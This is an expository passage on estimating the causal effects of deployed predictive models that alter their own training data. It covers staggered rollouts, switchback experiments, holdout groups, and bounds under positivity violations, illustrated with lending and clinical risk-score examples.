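In month 2, the new procedure in A raises the average default rate across the three regions by a third of a point. The forecast for month 3 rises by the same amount, which adds 0.17 points to the default rate in every region, including C, where the new procedure has not started. Comparing A with C gives an estimated effect of 1.17 − 0.17 = 1 point in the second month of use. If all three regions had started together, the second-month effect would have been 1.5 points.

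The regions also start with different versions of the forecast. A's first version is trained entirely on data from the old procedure, while C's is one that data from A and B have already pushed up. Default rates in the first month of use are therefore 1.42 points above their background level in C, compared with 1 point in A. A check for parallel trends before adoption would miss the problem because B and C change by the same amount up to month 2, and in month 3 only C is still waiting, so there is nothing to compare it with. Randomizing the order of adoption would not help either.

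### Extrapolating from a partial rollout

If people affect each other, the change in the overall average outcome during a rollout can be more informative than the difference between treated and untreated people. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, treat a growing random share of a population and extrapolate the average outcome to a share of 100%. They assume each person is affected only by certain others, but do not need to know which ones.

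Let F(p) be the average outcome when a random share p of people is treated. The full-deployment effect is F(1) − F(0). Cortez and colleagues prove that F is a polynomial whose degree, β, is the largest number of people whose treatments interact to affect someone's outcome. If the effects of individual treatments add up, β is 1 and F is a straight line. For a social platform that tests a "hangout room" for up to five people, β could be 5. The method requires a baseline measurement and β more, each at a different treated share.

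For β = 2 and shares of 0, 25% and 50%, the formula is

F(1) − F(0) = 2·F(0) − 8·F(0.25) + 6·F(0.5)

If the three averages are 10, 10.3125 and 10.75, the effect is 20 − 82.5 + 64.5 = 2. A straight line through the first and last averages would give only 1.5. The large coefficients magnify errors, so an error of 0.01 in the middle average changes the answer by 0.08. Cortez and colleagues' bound on the variance contains the factor (β/p)^(2β), where p is the final share. If the rollout stops at 20%, this factor is 25 for β = 1, 10,000 for β = 2 and about 11 million for β = 3. They recommend choosing a low β when the true one is unknown, which reduces the variance but may introduce bias. Their simulations use synthetic networks. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) adds that an analyst who knows the network may get better estimates by treating clusters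 of connected people together.

The lender's shared forecast suits this method in one respect. With no background rise, the average default rate eventually settles at 10 + 2p percent, which is linear in p, the share of borrowers under the new procedure. If that share is 20%, the average settles at 10.4%, and 0.4 ÷ 0.2 gives the correct effect of 2 points. But the method assumes that effects don't change over time. After one month, the average would be 10.2%, and the estimate would be 1 point instead of 2.

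A background rise distorts the estimate more, since a rise of 2 points would add 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 to it. Cortez and colleagues suggest measuring the background on people who remain untreated throughout and subtracting it. Under a shared forecast, however, the rollout also raises the untreated borrowers' default rate, from 10% to 10.2%. Subtracting that increase would leave an estimate of 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, which again leaves out the half of the effect that comes from retraining.

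### Switching the whole market back and forth

A lender with only one market can randomize over time. In a switchback experiment, it tosses a coin at the start of each period to decide whether the whole market gets the old or the new procedure. Positivity then holds for whole deployments, because each procedure has a probability of one half in every period, whatever happened in earlier periods.

What the experiment measures depends on the length of the periods. If the lender tosses the coin every month, the forecast reflects earlier tosses and is unrelated to the current one. The average difference between new and old months is therefore 1 point, the effect at a given forecast. If each toss applies to a block of several months, the difference grows within the block as it did with separate training. In the k-th month it is

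2 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ)

which reaches 1.97 in the sixth month. A comparison based on only the last month of each six-month block would come close to the full-deployment effect. But five years would provide only ten blocks, and the lender would discard most of the data.

Restoring the same saved model at the start of every block would stop one block from influencing the next through the training data, but it would not undo the debts borrowers took on in the previous block.

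### Controls from before the new version existed

With few regions left waiting, the lender may want to add borrowers from earlier months as controls. The same question arises in platform trials, which add and drop treatments over time while keeping a shared control group. *Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues, 2024) uses the Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial as an example. Its first stage compared the drug remdesivir with a placebo, and its second compared remdesivir plus baricitinib with remdesivir alone. Patients who received remdesivir alone in the first stage are non-concurrent controls for the combination, because the trial did not yet offer the combination when they joined.

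Suppose default rates under the old procedure are 10% in January and 12% in February, and the new procedure starts in February with a rate of 13%. Comparing the two procedures within February gives an effect of 1 percentage point. Pooling equal numbers of January and February controls gives a control average of 11% and an effect of 2 points.

Adjusting for the date people joined removes this bias, but it also removes most of the benefit of the older, non-concurrent controls. Santacatterina and colleagues study doubly robust estimators, which are correct if either the model of treatment assignment or the model of outcomes is correct. They show that in large samples, the older controls do not make these estimators more precise if the joining date alone determines which treatments are available. A simpler regression can gain precision from the older controls, but it may be biased if its outcome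 model is wrong. In the COVID-19 trial, their approach was 20% more precise than an estimator that ignored both the older controls and patients' characteristics. They conclude that recording characteristics that predict the outcome matters more than adding older controls.

They recommend estimating the effect only for people who joined while the treatment was available. Estimating the effect for everyone in the trial requires an assumption that can't be tested with the data, because people who joined earlier had zero probability of receiving the treatment. Similarly, February's data can't show how the new procedure would have affected January's borrowers.

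### A launch for everyone at once

When a company gives everyone a new version on the same day, it has no concurrent controls. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) proposes comparing users of the same language model version who use it for different tasks. A new version may improve more at coding than at creative writing, in which case programmers would see a larger improvement than novelists.

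The method rates each version on each kind of task, then averages the ratings for each user, weighted by how that user divided their time among the tasks during an earlier period. These weights stay fixed. Otherwise, a user who took up coding because the model had improved at it would appear to have received better quality by chance. A regression with a separate constant for each version relates quality to engagement, such as whether the user was active. The constants absorb the effects of the marketing, press coverage and seasonal changes that accompany a launch.

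Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with three versions and a known effect. The estimates recovered 81% to 88% of the effect. Most of the shortfall came from imprecise measurement of how users divided their time. Correcting for this gave an estimate of 1.017 for a true value of 1, with a confidence interval of 0.915 to 1.109. The estimates recovered only 62% of the effect with current instead of earlier weights, and 63% without the version constants.

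Synthetic data can't show whether the method's main assumption holds for real users, namely that the tasks people choose are unrelated to other causes of their engagement. In the simulation, the coding rating rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing rating from 2.79 to 3.77. Someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and the rest on creative writing goes from 3.36 to 4.28, while someone with the opposite split goes from 2.93 to 3.90. The gap between them is 0.43 before the improvement and 0.38 after it. Nearly all the variation is a lasting difference between coders and writers, with only a little coming from the new version. Tribbia adjusts for subscription type and earlier engagement, but acknowledges that the results would be biased if, for example, software engineers' engagement was following a different trend.

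Even if the assumption holds, the method does not identify the overall effect of the launch, because the version constants absorb anything a version does to all users equally, including any effect it has through the next version's training data.

### From a beta test to a full release

A company may also test a model on some of its users before releasing it to the rest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model predicts for everyone else after it has changed the behaviour of its test users. In one of their examples, a navigation app retrains on San Francisco drivers whose routes its forecasts have influenced, and is then released across the whole Bay Area.

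There are upper limits on how much worse the model could do on the full population than on the test data. These limits have one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that grows with the share of test users whose data change after the predictions. In the worst case, the test users behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks accurate during the test and fails after the release. The more a model changes its test users, the weaker the guarantee about how it will do on other people.

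Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The resulting limit on the extra error, with 95% confidence, is about 0.3 on the logarithmic loss scale, of which 0.29 comes from the changes in the data and only 0.01 from sampling. This limit is loose, since predicting a 50% chance for everyone would produce a total loss of only 0.69. The limits are wide because the theory allows almost any continuous response to predictions.

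The limits also assume that the test users are a random sample of the population. A beta test in San Francisco would not meet this condition, because the city's drivers are not a random sample of the Bay Area's. A test in randomly chosen job centres might come closer. The limits apply only to the accuracy of the predictions. A navigation app could predict traffic perfectly after its release without anyone knowing whether it had made journeys faster or slower.

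### How a successful model spoils its own data

Holdout groups come mainly from medicine, where doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show why updating such a score is hazardous. The first score, ρ₀, learns how the patient features X predict the outcome Y before any score is in use, so it estimates E[Y | X]. Doctors then use it to choose treatments, and the second score learns from the results. It therefore estimates

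E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

which is the risk when doctors have seen the first score. But the second score replaces the first, so this situation no longer exists. Suppose a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors respond to the first score by taking patients off it. A new score trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions would underestimate the drug's danger.

In an invented example, patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and their probability of treatment equals their score. The first score is 50%, so half the patients get treated and the average risk falls to 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 30%. The second score is therefore 30%, which leads to less treatment and a risk of 38%. Later scores are 34.8% and 36.1%, and they settle near 35.7%. If doctors instead treated all patients with a score of at least 40% and no others, the score would alternate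 between 50% and 10% forever.

As in performative prediction generally, successive scores settle at a stable point if the response to them is weak enough. Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores lead to more treatment, too strong a response tends to make the scores alternate between two values. They consider neither outcome desirable. For example, a doctor who reads the settled score of 35.7% as the risk without treatment will underestimate what treatment could achieve. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can produce worse results in use, which might lead a hospital to reject a real improvement.

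### What the held-out patients show

One remedy Liley and colleagues propose is to calculate no score for some patients in each period and train the next score only on those patients. Doctors treat them as they would have without a score, so their outcomes show the risk under usual care. This also at least partly breaks the retraining loop, because the current score no longer directly affects the next score's training data.

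Patients who were scored but not treated cannot replace the holdout group, because doctors usually had a reason for not treating them, and that reason may not be in the records.

If the hospital chooses the holdout group at random, comparing that group with the other patients also identifies the effect of using the score. Every patient had some chance of being in either group, so positivity holds for having a score and for having none. Like a service outage, a holdout group does not show whether one version is better than another. The effect it measures also depends on how long patients stay in the group. If the hospital draws a new group each year, the comparison measures what this year's score adds for patients whom earlier scores may already have affected. If the same patients stay in the group for ten years, it measures the effect of the whole series of versions.

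### How large should the group be?

A small holdout group produces an inaccurate new score for everyone else, while a large one leaves more people without any score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, write the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Here N is the total number of people and n is the number held out. The loss per person is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n people. If more training data always helps, but by less and less, the holdout group has a single best size. At that size, the added loss from holding out one more person equals the total reduction in loss for everyone who receives the slightly better score.

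For example, suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score. The best size is then

n = √(a·N ÷ (k₁ − c))

Suppose N is a million, a is 1, and having no score raises the chance of a bad outcome by 1 percentage point compared with having a perfectly trained score. The best size for the held-out group is then 10,000. That group has 100 extra bad outcomes, and the other 990,000 people have 99 extra because their score is imperfect. A group of 5,000 or 20,000 would raise the total from 199 to 249. The best size grows with the square root of N, so quadrupling the population only doubles it.

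Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the formula to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume that a health service updates the score every five years, with about 400,000 pregnancies between updates, and offers aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest scores. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with training.

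| Method | Best holdout size | Share of pregnancies | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a particular curve for k₂(n) | 10,271 | 2.6% | 8,172 |
| Lets the curve vary | 13,313 | 3.3% | 8,164 |

The two sizes differ by 30%, but the expected numbers of cases are almost the same, so the exact size hardly matters. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the group too large rather than too small, because cases can rise steeply when the score has too little training data. Their calculation also seems to contain a mistake. They report that aspirin leaves 63% of the original risk, but their formula for expected cases multiplies the risk of treated women by 0.37. This overstates how many cases the score prevents and may also change the best group size.

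The best holdout size for updating a score may be too small for measuring whether the score helps. By the paper's figures, a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia is 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points higher without a score than with one, depending on which of two baseline risk estimates is used. With the recommended 10,271 women held out, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.15 points. A hospital could therefore maintain a holdout group of that size for five years and still be unsure whether the score had any benefit.

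### Is it fair to withhold a useful model?

By the same figures, holding out 10,271 women would cause about 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that this looks "ethically tenuous", but argue that the alternatives are often worse. Without a holdout group, the health service must either keep an ageing score or train a new one on distorted data, and both would harm the whole population. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that total harm without holdout groups grows at least in proportion to the population size N, whereas with holdout groups it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), provided that the score is updated more often as the population grows.

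This argument relies on adding up harms across people, but most of the women who go without a score do not benefit from the next version. It is more convincing when usual care is already good and the outcome is mild. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give tooth decay as an example. They also accept that holdout groups are not an option if leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

The objection to withholding a model also assumes that the model is useful. Wisconsin's schools used dropout predictions for years, although the best estimate of the high-risk label's effect was consistent with no effect. When the benefit is that uncertain, a holdout group is closer to an ordinary clinical trial. If the benefit is well established, a staggered rollout may be easier to defend, because everyone eventually gets the model and the lottery only determines who gets it later.

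Holding out only people for whom the score makes little difference, such as patients clearly at low risk, would also reduce the harm. But positivity would then fail for high-risk patients, who need the score most, and the next score would have to extrapolate to them.

### Leakage into the holdout group

A holdout group shows the outcome under usual care only if the model does not influence that care. Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which features raise the score and use this knowledge when treating patients without scores. Suppose the risk is 20% under usual care and 12% when doctors have the score. If half of the improvement carries over, the held-out patients' risk is 16%. The measured effect is then 4 percentage points instead of 8, and a new model trained on this group would underestimate the risk under usual care.

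Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not greatly concerned by this leakage. If doctors have permanently learned something, the new usual care includes that knowledge, and the next score should reflect it. That is reasonable for training a score, but the comparison between the groups then measures only what the score still adds, not what doctors have already learned from it. To prevent leakage, they suggest having each doctor treat only held-out patients or only patients with scores. This would make the comparison less precise, as clustered assignment does in an A/B test.

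Separating the staff does not help if the model affects the held-out group through something everyone shares. A lender can offer its held-out borrowers a standard interest rate, but if its model causes their neighbours to default, local businesses may lose customers and the held-out borrowers may lose their jobs. A company can withhold a language model from some people, but they will still read text that others wrote with it.

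## What can be concluded when no variation can be arranged?

A lender may be unable to randomize, stagger a launch or hold anyone out, perhaps because the law requires it to treat all applicants under one published rule. It then can't estimate the effect of another version of its model as a single number from its data, but by combining the data with assumptions it may still be able to narrow the effect to a range. Statisticians call this partial identification.

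### From any rate to a range

Suppose 30% of borrowers default under the current version of the model, and the lender is considering a version it has never deployed. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so based on the data alone, the default rate under the new version could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the new version scores everyone 0.25 higher, and that the default rate can change by at most 0.4 per unit of the score. The rate can then differ from 0.30 by at most 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so it must be between 0.20 and 0.40.

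Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, use an interval of this form:

(average outcome at a treatment the data cover) ± L × (distance to the new treatment)

Here L limits how fast the average outcome can change. The value of 0.4 is an assumption, because records from a single version give one point on the response curve, and a curve of any steepness can pass through one point. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, suggest varying L to see how much the conclusion depends on it:

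| Assumed limit L | Possible default rate under the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 2.8 or more | 0 to 1 |

If the lender can tolerate a default rate of up to 0.45, the new version is acceptable for any L up to 0.6. People who know the market can then argue about whether 0.6 is a plausible limit.

Data from a second version would narrow the range. Suppose a version that scores everyone 0.2 higher than the new one had a default rate of 0.45. With L = 0.4, this allows 0.37 to 0.53, which overlaps the earlier range only from 0.37 to 0.40. If the second version's default rate had been 0.55, the two ranges would not overlap, and the limit of 0.4 would have to be too low. Overlapping ranges can't confirm a limit, however, because the response could be steeper somewhere between the versions.

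The range is also narrower if the old and new versions agree about most people. Khan and colleagues bound only the part of the average that comes from choices the old version never made. Suppose the versions agree about 90% of applicants, 30% of whom default, and each applicant is affected only by their own score. The overall default rate under the new version is then between 27% and 37%, however the other 10% respond.

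Bounds can weaken a finding that seemed secure. Koo and colleagues reanalysed data on pesticide mixtures and high blood pressure in mothers. Five of the seven pesticide classes had a correlation above 0.8 with another class, so changing one without the other produces combinations that are rare in the data. Methods that assumed positivity had suggested protective associations, but these were no longer supported when the researchers let outcomes vary modestly outside the region that the data cover well.

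A range can also be enough for a decision. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a risk assessment that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, set release terms for people who have been arrested. A published formula computes the scores, so nobody could have received a different recommendation. The researchers look for a new formula that does best in the worst case consistent with the data. Their method classifies more people as lower risk if they give a new violent crime a low enough weight, but keeps the existing formula if they give it a high one.

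### Bounds from an earlier trial

A company may have run a randomized trial of a model before retraining it. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the old trial to bound the average outcome under the new model. This requires running the new model on each person in the trial and knowing the correct answer for that person, such as a diagnosis that doctors later confirmed.

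Their method relies on two monotonicity assumptions:

- **Counterfactual correctness:** a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than a wrong prediction would.
- **Performance monotonicity:** when two models make the same prediction for a person, the model with the better record on similar people leads to an outcome at least as good if the prediction is correct, and at least as bad if it is wrong. The reasoning is that people trust accurate models more and so follow their mistakes more often too.

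They also assume that outcomes have a known minimum and maximum. Optionally, they assume that some neutral prediction, such as "no alert", has the same effect whichever model makes it.

Suppose the only data come from people whom no model has ever assessed, and outcomes run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In an invented example, the bounds are:

| New model's prediction | Share of people | Average outcome without a model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
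|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correct alert | 15% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| False alert | 15% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.795 |

The assumptions are that a correct alert can't make outcomes worse than no alert, and that a false alert can't make them better. The remaining bounds are the minimum and maximum possible outcomes. The average without a model, 0.72, falls inside the final range, as it would with any other numbers in the table. Under these assumptions, pre-deployment data alone can therefore never show whether a model would do more good than harm.

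Trial data from a model that raised alerts can replace some of the 0s and 1s. For a correct alert, a tested model that raised the same alert gives a lower bound if its record was worse and an upper bound if its record was better. For a false alert, the two bounds are swapped.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method using 1,891 defendants from a trial of the Dane County risk assessment. They kept the defendants' real characteristics and risk scores, but simulated how judges would respond to alerts and whether defendants would appear in court. The outcome is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher if the defendant appears in court, with a small penalty if bail is required. The last column gives the width of the range from an earlier method by Jacob Chen and Michael Oberst, which does not take into account whether individual predictions are correct.

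| New model | Data | Bounds | True value | Width | Width with earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts at scores above 1 | Trial of alerts above 3 against no alerts | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.331 | 0.704 |
| New scoring formula | Same trial | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.121 | 0.362 |
| Alerts at scores above 3 | No alerts | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.696 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Alerts at scores above 1 | No alerts | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.695 | 0.454 | 0.802 |

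Every range contains the true value, and the new ranges are between a third and just over half as wide as the old ones. But the simulated judges respond more strongly to alerts from more precise models, much as performance monotonicity requires, so the experiment shows how much the assumptions narrow the ranges, but not whether real judges satisfy them.

Counterfactual correctness fails if people act against a model's advice, or if a correct prediction provokes a harmful response. For example, a lender may respond to a high-risk score by charging more interest. Even if the score is correct, the higher rate makes the applicant more likely to default, and a mistaken low score would have served the applicant better. The method also requires that predictions do not change the correct answer. The lender would have to know whether each borrower would have defaulted at some standard rate, but it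 never learns this for borrowers who paid a different rate.

Performance monotonicity fails if, for example, a more accurate model is harder to understand and users ignore its correct alerts. The neutral-prediction assumption fails if a doctor takes silence from an accurate model as reassurance and skips a check. Trial data can refute these assumptions. Counterfactual correctness, for instance, is false if people did better on average when one tested model was wrong about them than when another was right. But these tests compare averages, so they can miss harm to individuals, and they can't show how people will react to a model they have not yet used. An analyst who doubts an assumption can drop it and use the minimum or maximum outcome instead, which widens the range but keeps it valid.

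The bounds also do not account for retraining. In Zhang and colleagues' causal graph, the model affects what happens to the people it assesses, but not the features or correct answers of people assessed later.

### Changing the question

Another proposal is to study an intervention that needs no positivity. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, asks what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment were multiplied by a number δ. A person with propensity π would then receive treatment with probability

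q = δπ ÷ (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a propensity of 25% becomes 33%. But if π = 0, then q = 0 ÷ 1 = 0, and if π = 1, then q = δ ÷ δ = 1, so nothing changes for people who could not have received the treatment or were certain to receive it. The effect can therefore be identified without positivity, although identification still requires exchangeability and no interference.

The lender charges every applicant with an irregular income the high rate. Among the 600 applicants with steady incomes, the propensity for the low rate is 75%. Doubling the odds raises it to 85.7% and lowers their default rate from 11.5% to 10.9%. The 400 applicants with irregular incomes stay at the high rate and a default rate of 30%, so the overall default rate falls from 18.9% to 18.5%. This is a valid answer, but it doesn't show how the low rate would affect people with irregular incomes.

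If a version is fully deterministic, every propensity is 0 or 1, so the intervention changes nothing for anyone at any value of δ. The estimated outcome is therefore the average already in the records. The same is true of whole versions when retraining is deterministic.

*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the aim of estimating incremental effects from that of estimating the average treatment effect, which compares treating everyone with treating no one. Kennedy describes incremental effects as "more descriptive than prescriptive". They suit a lender that already varies its decisions and wants to know what shifting them slightly would do, but not one that has to decide whether to replace its model.

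### Data from before deployment

Many organisations have records from before they used a model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, treat the periods with and without a model as two domains. They prove that features and outcomes from one domain are not enough to identify the average outcome in the other. Their solution is to measure what they call a domain pivot, a set of variables that accounts for the whole difference a model makes to the outcome. In the simplest case, this is the person's features X and the action A that someone takes after seeing the prediction. Then

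E[Y | X, do(new version)] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a, old data] × Pr(A = a | X, do(new version))

The old data show what follows each action, so the analyst only has to find out how often the new version would lead to each action. To find this out in a hospital, one doctor could see the prediction and write down a treatment, while another doctor who has not seen it treats the patient.

For a lender, the action is the interest rate. Suppose loan officers gave the high rate to 75% of applicants with irregular incomes before the lender had a model. As in the lender's original table, 30% defaulted at the high rate and 20% at the low rate, or 27.5% overall. The lender runs a new version of its model in the background and finds that it would give the high rate to 90% of these applicants. The predicted default rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%, so deployment would raise defaults in this group by 1.5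 percentage points.

This calculation relies on three assumptions. The version must affect defaults only through the recorded interest rate. Nothing unrecorded may have influenced both the loan officers' choices and defaults, so the calculation fails if officers gave lower rates to people who seemed reliable in person. Every combination of features and interest rate that the new version would produce must also have occurred in the old data. This is positivity for interest rates rather than versions, and the loan officers' discretion may have produced the variation it requires. Boeken and colleagues point out that the lender can't test the independence assumption before deployment, because it has no outcomes under the new version.

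In their own simulated example, a model identifies people at high risk, and an action then removes that risk. Deployment lowers the average rate of bad outcomes by 0.47. A model retrained on the resulting data wrongly rates these people as safe, nobody acts, and the rate rises by 0.47 again. The method predicts both changes before either model is deployed. (The formula they print for the risk would give changes of about 0.28, so the simulation seems to have used a steeper curve.)

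The method also assumes that the background causes of the outcome have the same distribution in both periods. If only the mix of recorded features has changed, the lender can apply the old averages to its current applicants. But suppose a recession adds 5 percentage points to the default rate at both interest rates. After deployment, 34% of applicants with irregular incomes default, compared with 27.5% in the old data. The lender would attribute all 6.5 points to the model, although the model caused only 1.5. The lender can't separate the two effects using old data, but it could with a holdout group, because that group would go through the same recession.

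Boeken and colleagues let earlier data determine the model version through retraining, but they assume that each period's outcomes are otherwise fresh draws from the same distribution. As in the stateless case, past defaults then have no direct influence on later ones. The assumption fails if they do, or if the lender introduced its model because it expected defaults to rise.

### What a simulator can add

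An organisation could also build a simulator of its market and test versions of the model there. The simulator can produce any history the organisation wants, and can follow the same history with different versions, so positivity holds inside it. But its results depend on how its builders assumed the market would respond to the model.

In the linear loop, a simulator built with feedback and one built without it can reproduce the lender's past equally well but give opposite predictions about whether shocks would grow or die out under the stronger rule u = 1.5x. Running either simulator a million times would reduce the random error in its prediction but would not show which simulator is right.

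Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, reach a similar conclusion about digital twins, which are simulators of particular real-world processes. They call a twin correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes under every sequence of actions, not just the actions people usually take. Observational data can't establish this without further assumptions, such as the absence of unrecorded confounders, but can show that a twin is wrong. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds that hold even with unrecorded confounders and check whether the twin's predictions fall outside them. They apply this test to a simulator of human physiology, using records of intensive care patients with sepsis.

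The lender can use a simple version of the test. Of its 1,000 applicants, 450 received the low rate and 45 of those defaulted. If everyone had received the low rate, anywhere from none to all of the other 550 might have defaulted, so the overall default rate would have been between 4.5% and 59.5%. A simulator that predicts 65% must be wrong, but simulators that predict 20% and 50% would both pass.

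A simulator can also help find bounds if the lender runs it with every response that fits the data, instead of only the most likely one. In the linear loop, the data fix a + 0.5b at 0.7. Under the rule u = 1.5x, the share of a shock that carries over to the next round is a + 1.5b, which equals 0.7 + b. If the lender knows only that a is between 0 and 1, the carry-over could be anything from 0.1 to 2.1, so shocks might almost vanish after one round or more than double. To be sure they would die out, the lender would need a reason from outside its records to believe that b is below 0.3.
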